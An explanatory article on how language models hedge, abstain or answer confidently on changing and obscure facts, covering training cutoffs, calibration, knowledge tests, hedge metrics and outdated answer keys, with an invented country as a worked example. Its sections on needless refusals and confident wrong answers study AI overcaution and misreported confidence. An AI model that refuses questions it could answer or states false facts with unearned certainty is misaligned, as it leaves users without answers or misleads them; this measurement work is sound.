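# Hedging and the limits of knowledge in language models, on changing and obscure facts

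## How a model can be wrong about a fact, and how it can say so

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions by producing text one small piece at a time. Researchers can grade its answers by comparing them with the truth and counting how many are right. They can also check whether the model hedges on questions beyond its knowledge or still gives an unqualified answer. A hedge is wording that makes an answer less committed, such as "probably", "as of my last update" or "I don't know".

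A model that gets most facts right can still fail to say when it doesn't know something. It might answer nine questions in ten correctly and the tenth wrongly in the same tone. Another model might answer only two in ten correctly but say that it doesn't know the other eight. Saying so matters most for facts that change, such as office holders, prices and exchange rates, and for facts that hardly anyone has written about, because these are where a model is most likely to have the wrong answer or none.

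### What a model answers from

During training, a developer has the model predict each next piece of an enormous quantity of text. Each error leads to small adjustments in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, that improve its predictions. The finished model keeps the parameters but not the text. What it can state about the world from the parameters alone is usually called parametric knowledge. Many products now add a search tool that lets the model read current web pages before it answers, but without that tool it has only parametric knowledge.

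To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. No step looks up the answer in a record. The model can produce a name in the same fluent sentence whether the name is based on ten thousand newspaper articles in its training data or on a faint resemblance to other names.

A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that the knowledge stored in a model's parameters stays fixed after that date while facts change. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the cutoffs of its models as January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2023 for the older Claude Opus 3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, so it lacked at least four months of news on its first day, and the gap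 grows for as long as people use it.

A single cutoff date somewhat overstates how current a model's knowledge is. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two dates for each model, the end of the training data and an often earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For one model, these are January 2026 and August 2025. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that developers' dates can also differ from the point at which a model's knowledge of events measurably ends. This is presumably in part because people keep writing about a given month for years, so the training data has less about the last months before a cutoff. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 2, a Meta model with training text into 2022, tended to answer with facts from around 2019.

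A model also has no clock. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's own apps supply the current date at the start of every conversation in a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's first message. Updates to those prompts do not reach developers who connect to the model through its programming interface, so these developers have to supply the date themselves if they want the model to have it.

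When nobody tells a model the current date, it falls back on its training. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year under this condition, and models tuned to follow instructions gave a year within one year of their training cutoff. They also inferred the year from the models' verb tenses. After the opening "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was". If the year is late enough, it continues with "is" or "will", and the year at which these become more likely than "was" is the model's implied present. A system prompt with a different year changed the stated year in 94.6% of trials and the implied year in 1.7%. So a model can give today's date correctly and still use tenses as if the current year were the one in which its training text ended.

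Even if a model uses the current date perfectly, the date shows only that time has passed, not what has happened since, so developers sometimes supply the facts by hand. Simon Willison, a programmer who reads Anthropic's published prompts closely, points to a line in the instructions for the Claude 4.6 models stating that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Without it, he writes, the model would deny this, because its cutoff combined badly with what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. Yet Anthropic gives August 2025 as the end of those models' training data, so older text outweighed the data from the seven months after the inauguration. Anthropic dropped the line for version 4.7, which has a later cutoff, but it still adds recent facts to its prompts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes a suspension of two other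 Claude models in June 2026 and adds that this notice is the model's only source for it.

### Three kinds of question

Suppose someone puts three questions to a model without search.

The chemical symbol for gold is a stable, well-known fact. Many textbooks give it, and they agree.

An obscure fact is one that appears rarely in training text, whether or not it ever changes. For example, a single local history records that the public library in Zenda, a small town in the invented country of Ruritania, opened in 1911. *Large Language Models Hallucination* lists such rarely mentioned knowledge among the things models are especially prone to get wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) offers a reason: spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, while an arbitrary fact such as a pet's birthday follows no pattern. The library is if anything a worse case, because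 small-town libraries have typical opening dates, so a model can easily produce a plausible year.

The answer to "Who is the prime minister of Ruritania?" is a volatile fact, which means that the correct answer changes over time. Ruritania is a large country, and its newspapers print the prime minister's name every day. Anna Sapt was prime minister when the training text ended, and Josef Marek replaced her three months later.

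Real volatile facts change in less orderly ways. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) checks older question sets for official answers that have expired. Some had changed on schedule. One set gave Beijing as the site of the next Winter Olympics. By 2025 the correct answer was Milan, and that answer expired too after the Milan Games in February 2026. Other answers changed without a schedule, as when South Africa replaced Nigeria as the largest economy in Africa. A fact can also be both obscure and volatile, such as who coaches a minor football club.

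For each question, the model can commit to an answer without hedging, hedge its answer, or abstain. Abstaining, which means giving no answer, is the strongest hedge.

| Question | Committed answer | Hedged answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol for gold | "Au." | "I think it is Au, but please check." | "I don't know." |
| Opening of the Zenda library | "It opened in 1911." | "Possibly around 1911, though I may be wrong." | "I don't know when it opened." |
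| Prime minister of Ruritania | "Anna Sapt." | "Anna Sapt, as of my last update." | "I can't tell you who holds the office now." |

The hedged answers express two kinds of doubt. "I may be wrong" means that the model may not have learned the fact correctly, while "As of my last update" means that the fact may have changed since training. The second hedge can be good advice even when the model has an excellent basis for the name Sapt.

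The best response depends on the question. For the question about gold, hedging is a nuisance and abstaining is a failure. For the library, abstaining is sensible unless the model did learn the year in training. For the prime minister of Ruritania, the hedged answer is probably best, since it gives a name that was recently correct and warns the reader to look it up. A model that attached the same warning to every answer would also add it to facts like the one about gold, where it isn't needed.

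Abstentions also complicate grading, because a model can decline to answer as well as be right or wrong. Anthropic (2026), in its summary report on Claude Sonnet 5.5, describes a test of factual questions on 41 subjects, taken without internet access, in which graders marked each answer right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than its predecessor Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong. If both models were given the same questions, Sonnet 5.5 must have declined less often. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and anyone who combines the results into a single score has to decide this.

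### Hallucinations, stale answers and confabulations

A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination, though researchers disagree on what the term covers. OpenAI uses it broadly, for "plausible but false statements". In its example, a chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers behind the work.

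*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines "hallucination" more narrowly. The term developed around tasks such as summarising and translating, where a grader could check the output against a source text. An open question has no source text, so researchers had to choose between checking the answer against the world and checking it against the model's training data. *HalluLens* uses the training data. In one of its examples, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 is asked, after the Paris Games of 2024, where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, but it is not a hallucination by this definition because it agrees with the training data. In another example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model describes its unique collection of novels, which is a hallucination by either standard.

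The broad definition is the workable one for grading, provided that graders still distinguish the two kinds of error within it. Few outsiders can inspect a model's training data, and most tests have only a list of correct answers, so they count all wrong answers the same way. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) accepts as an approximation but calls imperfect for long answers. There is still a good case for the narrow definition, because the two errors need different fixes. A model that is wrong about the Olympics needs newer information, while one that invents a bookshop needs to abstain.

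A stale answer was right when the training data were written but is wrong now, such as naming Anna Sapt as prime minister of Ruritania after Marek has taken over. Naming Viktor Rassen, who never held the office, is a confabulation, an answer that was never right. One way to tell them apart is to check whether adding an earlier date would make the answer true. "Anna Sapt was prime minister when the training text ended" is true, but the same claim about Rassen is false for any date.

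Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, made much the same distinction with 1,342 real facts, such as heads of government, football coaches and company owners. They used the public database Wikidata to list who or what had held each position and when. They could then check a model's answer against the whole list, while an ordinary grader would check it against only the current entry. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, a version of Llama 2 with a cutoff of September 2022 named Wolf, who had been governor at the cutoff. The right answer was Shapiro. Asked who coaches the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it named Bilić, who appears nowhere in the club's list. The name may have come from Lokomotiv Moscow, which Slaven Bilić once coached. The tone would not have helped a reader tell these two answers apart, or tell either from a correct one. Elbadry and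 colleagues write that outdated answers come with the same fluency and confidence.

### Calibration

A model can reasonably express confidence if it is right as often as that confidence implies. This match between stated confidence and accuracy is called calibration. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and marks each one "80% sure". It is well calibrated at that level if 80 of them are right, overconfident if only 60 are, and underconfident if 95 are.

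Calibration describes a set of answers, not a single one, and a model can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. A model that answered 100 true-or-false questions by tossing a coin, and marked every answer "50% sure", would be close to perfectly calibrated.

A model's stated confidence can match its overall accuracy and still be wrong for each kind of fact. Suppose a model marks 100 answers "80% sure", 50 about stable facts and 50 about volatile ones, and gets all 50 of the stable facts right but only 30 of the volatile ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but its accuracy is 100% on the stable facts and 60% on the volatile ones. The name of a country's prime minister is a volatile fact, so the 60% rate applies to someone who asks for it.

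### From the wording to the truth

When a model answers "Anna Sapt" without hedging, a reader who takes her to be prime minister assumes that the wording reflects the model's confidence, that the confidence matches what the model learned, and that what it learned is still true. Any one of these assumptions can be false even if the other two are true.

A model's wording can express more certainty than the probability it assigns to an answer. For instance, it may write "It opened in 1911" even though it gives 1911 a probability of only 30%, which is about how often it is right on such questions. That probability could have warned the reader, but the answer doesn't convey it. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* reports research in which models tended not to put their uncertainty into words, possibly because their training text contained few examples of anyone doing so.

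A model can also state its confidence accurately when that confidence is too high. For example, it may write "I am 95% sure it opened in 1911" about a small-town library, and its internal probability may be 95%, but it learned so little about such libraries in training that only a third of these answers are right. The same survey describes models that do badly on unfamiliar topics while their confidence stays high. Its evidence on both points covers models from 2024 and earlier, so it shows that these failures occur but is a poor guide to how common they are in current systems.

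The remaining failure can occur even when the model's wording matches its confidence and its confidence matches the training text. Suppose a model is asked to name a country's prime minister and answers "Anna Sapt" with 99% confidence. The training text overwhelmingly supported that name, but she left office three months after the text ended. Any warning to the reader would have to be based on the kind of question, because the name of a prime minister can change in a way that the symbol for gold does not.

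## What it means to say that a model knows a fact

Whether a model should abstain on the question about the Zenda library depends on whether it knows the year. Researchers can't observe its knowledge directly, so they infer it from the model's answers or from measurements of the numbers inside the model. Different methods can give different results for the same model and fact.

A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the facts it can reliably produce from its own parameters and those it cannot. This line is hard to draw mainly because "reliably" is hard to define.

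### Three boundaries, one inside another

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* defines knowing a fact by treating the fact as a set of question-and-answer pairs, one for each way of asking about it. A model passes on a pair if it assigns the right answer a probability above some threshold. The survey doesn't set the threshold. At 0.5, the right answer has to be more probable than all the wrong ones together, while at 0.1 a model could pass and still be wrong almost nine times in ten.

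The survey then draws three boundaries. The outward boundary contains the facts on which the model passes for every wording that researchers tried. The parametric boundary is wider and contains any fact on which the model would pass for at least one possible wording, tried or not. The universal boundary contains everything that people know and can express as a question and answer. Nobody can try every wording, so researchers observe only the outward boundary, and each wording they add can shrink it but never widen it.

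These boundaries separate four types of knowledge, which the survey illustrates as follows.

| Type | Meaning | The survey's example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | Right on every wording tried | The model denies that the earth is flat, even after a prompt claiming that it is |
| Prompt-sensitive known | Right on some wordings only | After the same false claim the model agrees that the earth is flat, but it gets the answer right when told to think step by step |
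| Model-specific unknown | Wrong on every wording, though people know the answer | Asked for the US president after the 2024 election, the model names Joe Biden |
| Model-agnostic unknown | People don't know the answer either | Asked when Neil Armstrong set foot on Mars, the model answers 20 July 1969 |

The Mars example is an odd choice, because people know that Armstrong never went there. The name of Ruritania's prime minister thirty years from now would fit the definition better. The survey classes the stale answer in the Biden example as missing knowledge. That makes sense as long as each changing fact is tied to a date, so that last year's president and this year's count as two facts.

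### Tests of knowing

The test that needs the least computation uses a single answer. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, place a question inside the model's knowledge boundary if the model answers it correctly when the program always picks the most probable next piece of text. The result is the same on every run, but they call the test a heuristic, not an absolute measure. For one thing, the most probable first word doesn't always begin the most probable answer.

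A second approach is repeated sampling, in which the researcher asks the model the same question many times and records how often the answer is right. The answers can vary because the program picks each piece of text at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses 20 answers per question and scores each question from 0/20 to 20/20. Knowledge then comes in degrees, and anyone who wants a yes or no has to choose a cutoff.

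Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They wrote several questions about each fact and sampled eight answers per question from each model. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two differently worded questions ask for the bassist, and two reversed ones ask for the band. Under the paper's definition, a model knows the fact if it answers each of the four questions correctly more than half the time.

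They also used a far more lenient test of whether the model has stored the fact at all. They gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about what comes next. If the model succeeded at either task, they counted the fact as "encoded".

GPT-5, an OpenAI model, encoded 95.3% of the facts but knew only 61.8% when it had to answer at once. The share it knew rose to 84.1% when Calderon and colleagues included the facts it could produce only by "thinking", or writing out intermediate text before the answer.

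The direction of the question accounts for part of the gap. GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and reversed questions about 74%. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, but these compared overall success rates, so answers about individual facts could still have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Most of the models did slightly better on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had four options to choose from. They could pick out an answer, such as the name of a band, even when they couldn't produce it unprompted.

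The verdicts can differ widely for a single fact, as with the library in Zenda. Suppose a model is asked for the year 20 times and answers 1911 nine times, 1912 six times and some other year five times.

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The most probable answer is 1911 | Known |
| Repeated sampling, more than half right | 9 of 20 | Not known |
| Questions in both directions | Asked which town opened a library in 1911, it names another town | Not known |
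| Forced choice | It picks 1911 over 1862, 1948 and 1987 | Known |
| Completing the source passage | It fills in 1911 | Known |

### Correcting for guesses

Forced choice has the drawback that a model can be right by luck. If a model gets 70% of four-option questions right, some of those answers are probably guesses. Let *k* be the share of facts it knows, and assume that it guesses blindly on the rest and so gets a quarter of them right. Then

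0.70 = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25, so *k* = (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60.

If a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 of those right, it answers 70 correctly but knows only 60. To compare tasks, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) corrected for such guesses by rescaling accuracy so that chance was 0 and a perfect score was 1.

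The correction can't identify the ten lucky answers, and it fails if the guesses aren't blind. A model that can rule out two options whenever it doesn't know the answer will guess right half the time. A score of 70% then implies that it knows only (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 40%. The correction can also underestimate what the model knows. If the wrong options are popular misconceptions and the model guesses right only 10% of the time, it knows about 67%.

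Asking a question repeatedly catches some lucky guesses but not others. Calderon and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question eight times, shuffling the options so that the right one appeared under each letter twice. A model that always picks A scores two out of eight and fails. One that picks at random gets more than half right on just under 3% of questions. But a model that prefers 1911 because it looks like a typical year for a small-town library will pick it all eight times, and will pass if 1911 happens to be right.

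A forced-choice question also requires only that one option look better than the others. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced an option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model was biased against choosing that option. Their models are four years old, so the effect may be a different size in current ones.

### Right answers without knowledge

Repeated sampling removes most lucky guesses, but not when a question has many correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number (the product of two smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. About three-quarters of these numbers are composite, so a model that picks at random would appear to have a 0.75 probability of knowing the answer.

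Educated guesses are harder to classify. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5-mini had not encoded 3.2% of the facts but got them right by thinking. They suggest that a model might work out where Oasis played its first gig from the facts that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk, a Manchester club, put on new bands. People know many things through this kind of reasoning, but it would also lead a model to name the Boardwalk for a Manchester band that played its first gig elsewhere. Whether to call it knowledge therefore depends on how often such reasoning gives the right answer.

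A model can be right about a volatile fact simply because the fact hasn't changed. If Anna Sapt is still in office a month after the training text ends, a model that names her is correct, but it has no information about that month. To control for this, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of dated facts about the US economy, counts a numerical fact towards a model's knowledge only if repeating the previous month's value would give the wrong answer. This rule excludes 886 of its 1,893 numerical facts, or nearly half.

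A fact that a model produces under only one wording is inside the survey's parametric boundary but outside the outward one. Obscure facts are especially likely to fall between the two boundaries. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, encoded 99.5% of the tested facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it could produce 84.6% and 63.3% of those encoded facts, respectively. The Zenda library is probably more obscure than anything in this test, since even the least-viewed pages are on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues also left out facts that change over time, so their high encoding figures don't apply to them.

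### Knowledge that a model does not put into words

A model may also hold information that doesn't come out in its answers. To look for such information, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, it pairs every right answer with every wrong one and computes the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

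The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it produces the answer or the probability that it replies "True" when shown the answer. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. If the probe ranks answers better than any score based on the output, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge.

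One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones made eight pairs. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs, its "True" replies did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

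Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar gap, with probes picking the right option more often than the models did.

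This may not be the same as ordinary knowledge. In that 9% of cases, Gekhman and colleagues had to add the right answer to the candidates by hand, so the result is closer to recognising an answer than to recalling it. They also tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used one wording for each question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might bring out facts that seem hidden. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't produce directly.

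A more basic objection is that a probe may detect whether the model has recalled something, true or not. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models that had retrieved wrong information had the same internal states as when they were right.

Hidden knowledge is also of little use to someone who only sees the answers. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers a model had produced, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Someone who asks about the B58 will most likely read "BMW", and a hedge would serve them better.

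### Predicting whether the model will know

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to predict, before answering a question, whether it would know the answer. They first sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 of the answers to a question were right, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The model learned to output the probability that it would answer correctly, which they called P(IK).

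This worked well on new trivia questions. For the largest model, the chance that a question it could answer got a higher score than one it couldn't was 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The chance was only 0.61 on a task of completing passages from stories, which the training had not covered. The score did respond to new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

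Kadavath and colleagues recognised that the model might just be learning which questions are hard for anyone. To check, they took two models trained on different texts and looked at the questions that only one of them got right. The first model's P(IK) averaged 46% on questions that only it could answer and 41% on those that only the other could. The second model's gap was about seven points. So the score reflected what the particular model knew, but only slightly.

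Later research casts doubt on even that small advantage. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict their own correctness and each other's. Neither had an advantage in predicting its own, and Qwen was better than Llama at predicting when Llama would be right. *Masked by Consensus* describes the matter as still disputed, but the favourable evidence it cites is about models predicting their choices or explaining their internal computations, not about knowing whether a fact is right.

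Researchers have also found ways to get a prediction with less computation. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activations after it had read a question and before it wrote anything. Probes trained on trivia also predicted whether the model would answer other sets of factual questions correctly, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. Chen and colleagues avoid training by asking the model whether it can answer and using the probability of "yes". This scored about 0.65 on trivia for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Kadavath and colleagues got 0.86 on the same scale from a much larger trained model.

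### What makes a hedge justified

A hedge is justified if the model doesn't know the fact and needless if it does, so how we classify a hedge depends on how we test whether the model knows the fact. In the example above, "I don't know when it opened" is a needless hedge under the one-answer test but a justified one under repeated sampling.

The choice of standard can reverse the assessment of a whole model. Answering without thinking, GPT-5 failed to know about 38% of the facts in the Wikipedia test by the four-question standard. If it had hedged on exactly those facts, every hedge would have been justified by that standard, but nearly nine in ten would have been needless by the encoding standard, because the model had the facts stored.

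The encoding standard seems too generous for judging hedges, since people who ask a question rarely have the source passage to paste before it. A better test uses questions like those people actually ask, with thinking on or off as it would be for them, and samples several answers to each. For changing facts, it should also attach a date to each question and give no credit when the previous value would also have been right.

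## Scoring by hedging and scoring by correctness

Once researchers have decided which facts a model knows, they can sort its answers by whether it knew the fact and whether it hedged.

| | Committed answer | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the fact | Useful answer | Needless hedge |
| The model doesn't know the fact | Guess, usually wrong | Justified hedge |

Ordinary grading counts the answers that match an answer key, regardless of the rows of this table. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat every hedge as an abstention for now, so each response is a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention.

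### Six measures and three models

- Accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions
- Justified hedge rate = hedges on unknown facts ÷ all unknown facts
- Needless hedge rate = hedges on known facts ÷ all known facts
- Difference in hedge rates = justified hedge rate − needless hedge rate
- Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all responses that aren't right, including abstentions
- Net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

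Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, and each knows the answers to the same 60. Model A never hedges. It gets those 60 right and guesses right on 4 of the other 40. Model B hedges on 5 of the questions it knows and 36 of those it doesn't, and guesses wrong on the other 4. Model C replies "I don't know" to everything.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64 | 55 | 0 |
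| Wrong | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Declined | 0 | 41 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 55% | 0% |
| Net score | 28 | 51 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Justified hedge rate | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Needless hedge rate | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Difference in hedge rates | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |

Model A ranks first on accuracy, which counts its lucky guesses and doesn't penalize its 36 errors. Model B ranks first on the net score, which subtracts a point for each error. B would stay ahead of A with any penalty above about 0.28 of the credit for a right answer. Model C's net score of 0 is better than it looks. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, note that a model that always abstained would have come fourth of 36 on their test.

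Model C has the lowest hallucination rate, but only because it never answers. A model that hedged on nine questions in ten at random would do almost as well. About 6 of its answers would be facts it had learned and about 4 would be guesses, so at most 4 of the 94 responses that weren't right would be wrong. That is a hallucination rate of 4%, less than half of Model B's, even though the model's hedges don't depend on what it has learned. Any model that never abstains has a rate of 100%, even if it makes only one error in a thousand questions. So a low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model hedges when it lacks the answer.

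The difference in hedge rates is 0 for Models A and C and for the random hedger, but it doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that knew 5 answers in 100 and hedged on exactly the other 95 would get a perfect 1. The net score, in contrast, can be high for a model that never hedges. A model that knew 90 answers and guessed wrong on the other 10 would get 80. It makes sense to report accuracy alongside the difference in hedge rates.

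### Finding the needless refusals

The table for Model B assumes that we know which of its 41 refused questions it could have answered. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, find this out with two runs. In the first, the model may refuse questions. In the second, they instruct it to answer every question it refused.

Suppose Model B gets 9 of its 41 refused questions right on the second run, 5 because it knows the answers and 4 by luck. The second run can't separate the two, so all 9 count as needless refusals, out of the 64 questions the model gets right when it has to answer. The other 32 refusals count as justified, out of the remaining 36 questions. The difference in hedge rates is then 0.75 instead of 0.82.

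The difference also depends on how cautious the model is overall. Suppose we prompt Model B to be careful, and it now hedges on all 40 unknown facts but also on 25 known ones. The difference falls to 0.58, even if its estimates of which questions are riskier haven't changed.

Pan and colleagues propose a measure that is meant to stay stable under such changes. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. It is 1 if, for any two questions, the model is more likely to refuse the one it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two chances are unrelated. They can't observe these chances directly because the model either refuses or answers each question only once. Instead, they estimate the correlation from four counts (refused or answered, right or wrong when forced to answer), assuming the two chances follow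 a joint normal distribution after rescaling. Model B's counts would give an index of about 0.91. Five real models averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia.

Pan and colleagues tested the index by giving five models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. They compared the index with the F-score, which averages a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted. Across the prompts, the F-score's standard deviation was 22% of its mean, and the index's was 9%.

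### Calibration error and AUROC

In some tests, the model states its confidence in each answer as a percentage. To compute the calibration error, a researcher groups the answers by stated confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose a model marks 50 answers "90% sure" and gets 40 of them right, and marks 50 others "60% sure" and gets 20 right. The gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the calibration error is 15 points.

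AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means the model ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. The 0.86 that Kadavath and colleagues obtained for P(IK) on trivia questions was an AUROC.

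A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. The coin-tossing model that is always "50% sure" has a calibration error close to zero but an AUROC of only 0.5. A model that is 99% sure of all its right answers and 98% sure of all its wrong ones has a perfect AUROC of 1. But if half of its answers are wrong, its calibration error is nearly 50 points, and its percentages would badly mislead a reader.

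Words like "probably" have no number attached, so researchers can check whether more confident wording goes with higher accuracy, but they can't measure calibration error. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) groups a Qwen model's answers by their wording. The model was right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident or certain, 41.7% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". Accuracy rose with expressed confidence, as it should, but about two-thirds of the model's answers contained no such wording, and 58.7% of those were right.

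AUROC can also be computed when the only signal is whether the model hedged, and it then equals 0.5 plus half the difference in hedge rates. That gives 0.91 for Model B and 0.5 for Models A and C.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions and recorded the hedges the models added unprompted. They asked each question in full and again with a key detail missing, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and the AUROC was 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. A hedge was therefore some evidence of an error, but three-quarters of the wrong answers had none. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but not "likely". With a broader definition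 they would have found more hedges, though probably on right answers as well as wrong ones.

They also report coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Model B's coverage is 59% and its selective risk is 7%. Both measures are needed because a model can reduce its risk by answering only easy questions. In the experiment, when the detail was missing, the models often asked what the question meant, so coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3%. Selective risk still rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

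### Answer keys that expire

Accuracy, net score and hallucination rate are only as good as the answer key. For a volatile fact, the key itself can become stale.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how often this had happened in five widely used question sets. One set, SelfAware, gives China as the world's most populous country, but by 2025 it was India. Jiang and colleagues had a Qwen model pick out the questions whose answers can change, taking the majority of three votes on each. They then searched the web for current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. Their "dataset drift score" is the share of those questions for which the web answer differed from the answer key. The last column below multiplies this score by the share of each set's questions whose answers can change.

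| Question set | Released | Changeable questions | Drift score | Outdated share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

The effect on a model's overall score is modest, because most questions in these sets have stable answers, but it is large on the changeable questions. Jiang and colleagues define the "evaluation misleading rate" as the share of changeable questions on which a model's answer is current but does not match the key. For GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, this was between 17% and 24%, depending on the set. They also define the "temporal alignment gap" as a model's rate of agreement with the web minus its rate of agreement with the key. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini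 agreed with the web on 37.0% of the changeable questions and with the key on 23.9%, a gap of 13 points. About 70% of the gaps across the eight models and five sets were positive, meaning that the model agreed more with the web than with the key.

An old source text can reverse the gap. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage, and some passages are as outdated as the answer key. GPT-4o-mini's gap on BoolQ was +4 points without the passages and −15 with them.

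The drift scores are rough. Reviewers checked 105 of the web answers and judged 89.5% of them accurate, so some keys may look outdated only because the search went wrong. A check of the Qwen model's choices on 150 questions implies that about one in six of the questions it picked had a stable answer. The BoolQ score is also hard to reconcile with other results. GPT-4o-mini gave the web's answer on 77.8% of the changeable BoolQ questions, including 17.1% where the key marked that answer wrong. On the other 60.7%, its answer matched both the web and the key, so the two must have agreed. Unless the grading was inconsistent, at most 39% of those keys were outdated, well below the drift score of 64%. The other four scores run from 24% to 37%, which is still a serious problem for anyone testing volatile facts.

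One remedy is to keep updating the answer key. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, and promised to revise its answers regularly. To make that manageable, they left out facts likely to change more than once a week, which excludes most prices and exchange rates. *OKBench* (2025) notes that FreshQA still depends on regular human work. Another set, RealTime QA, takes about 30 new questions a week from news quizzes, so its coverage depends on what the quiz writers choose.

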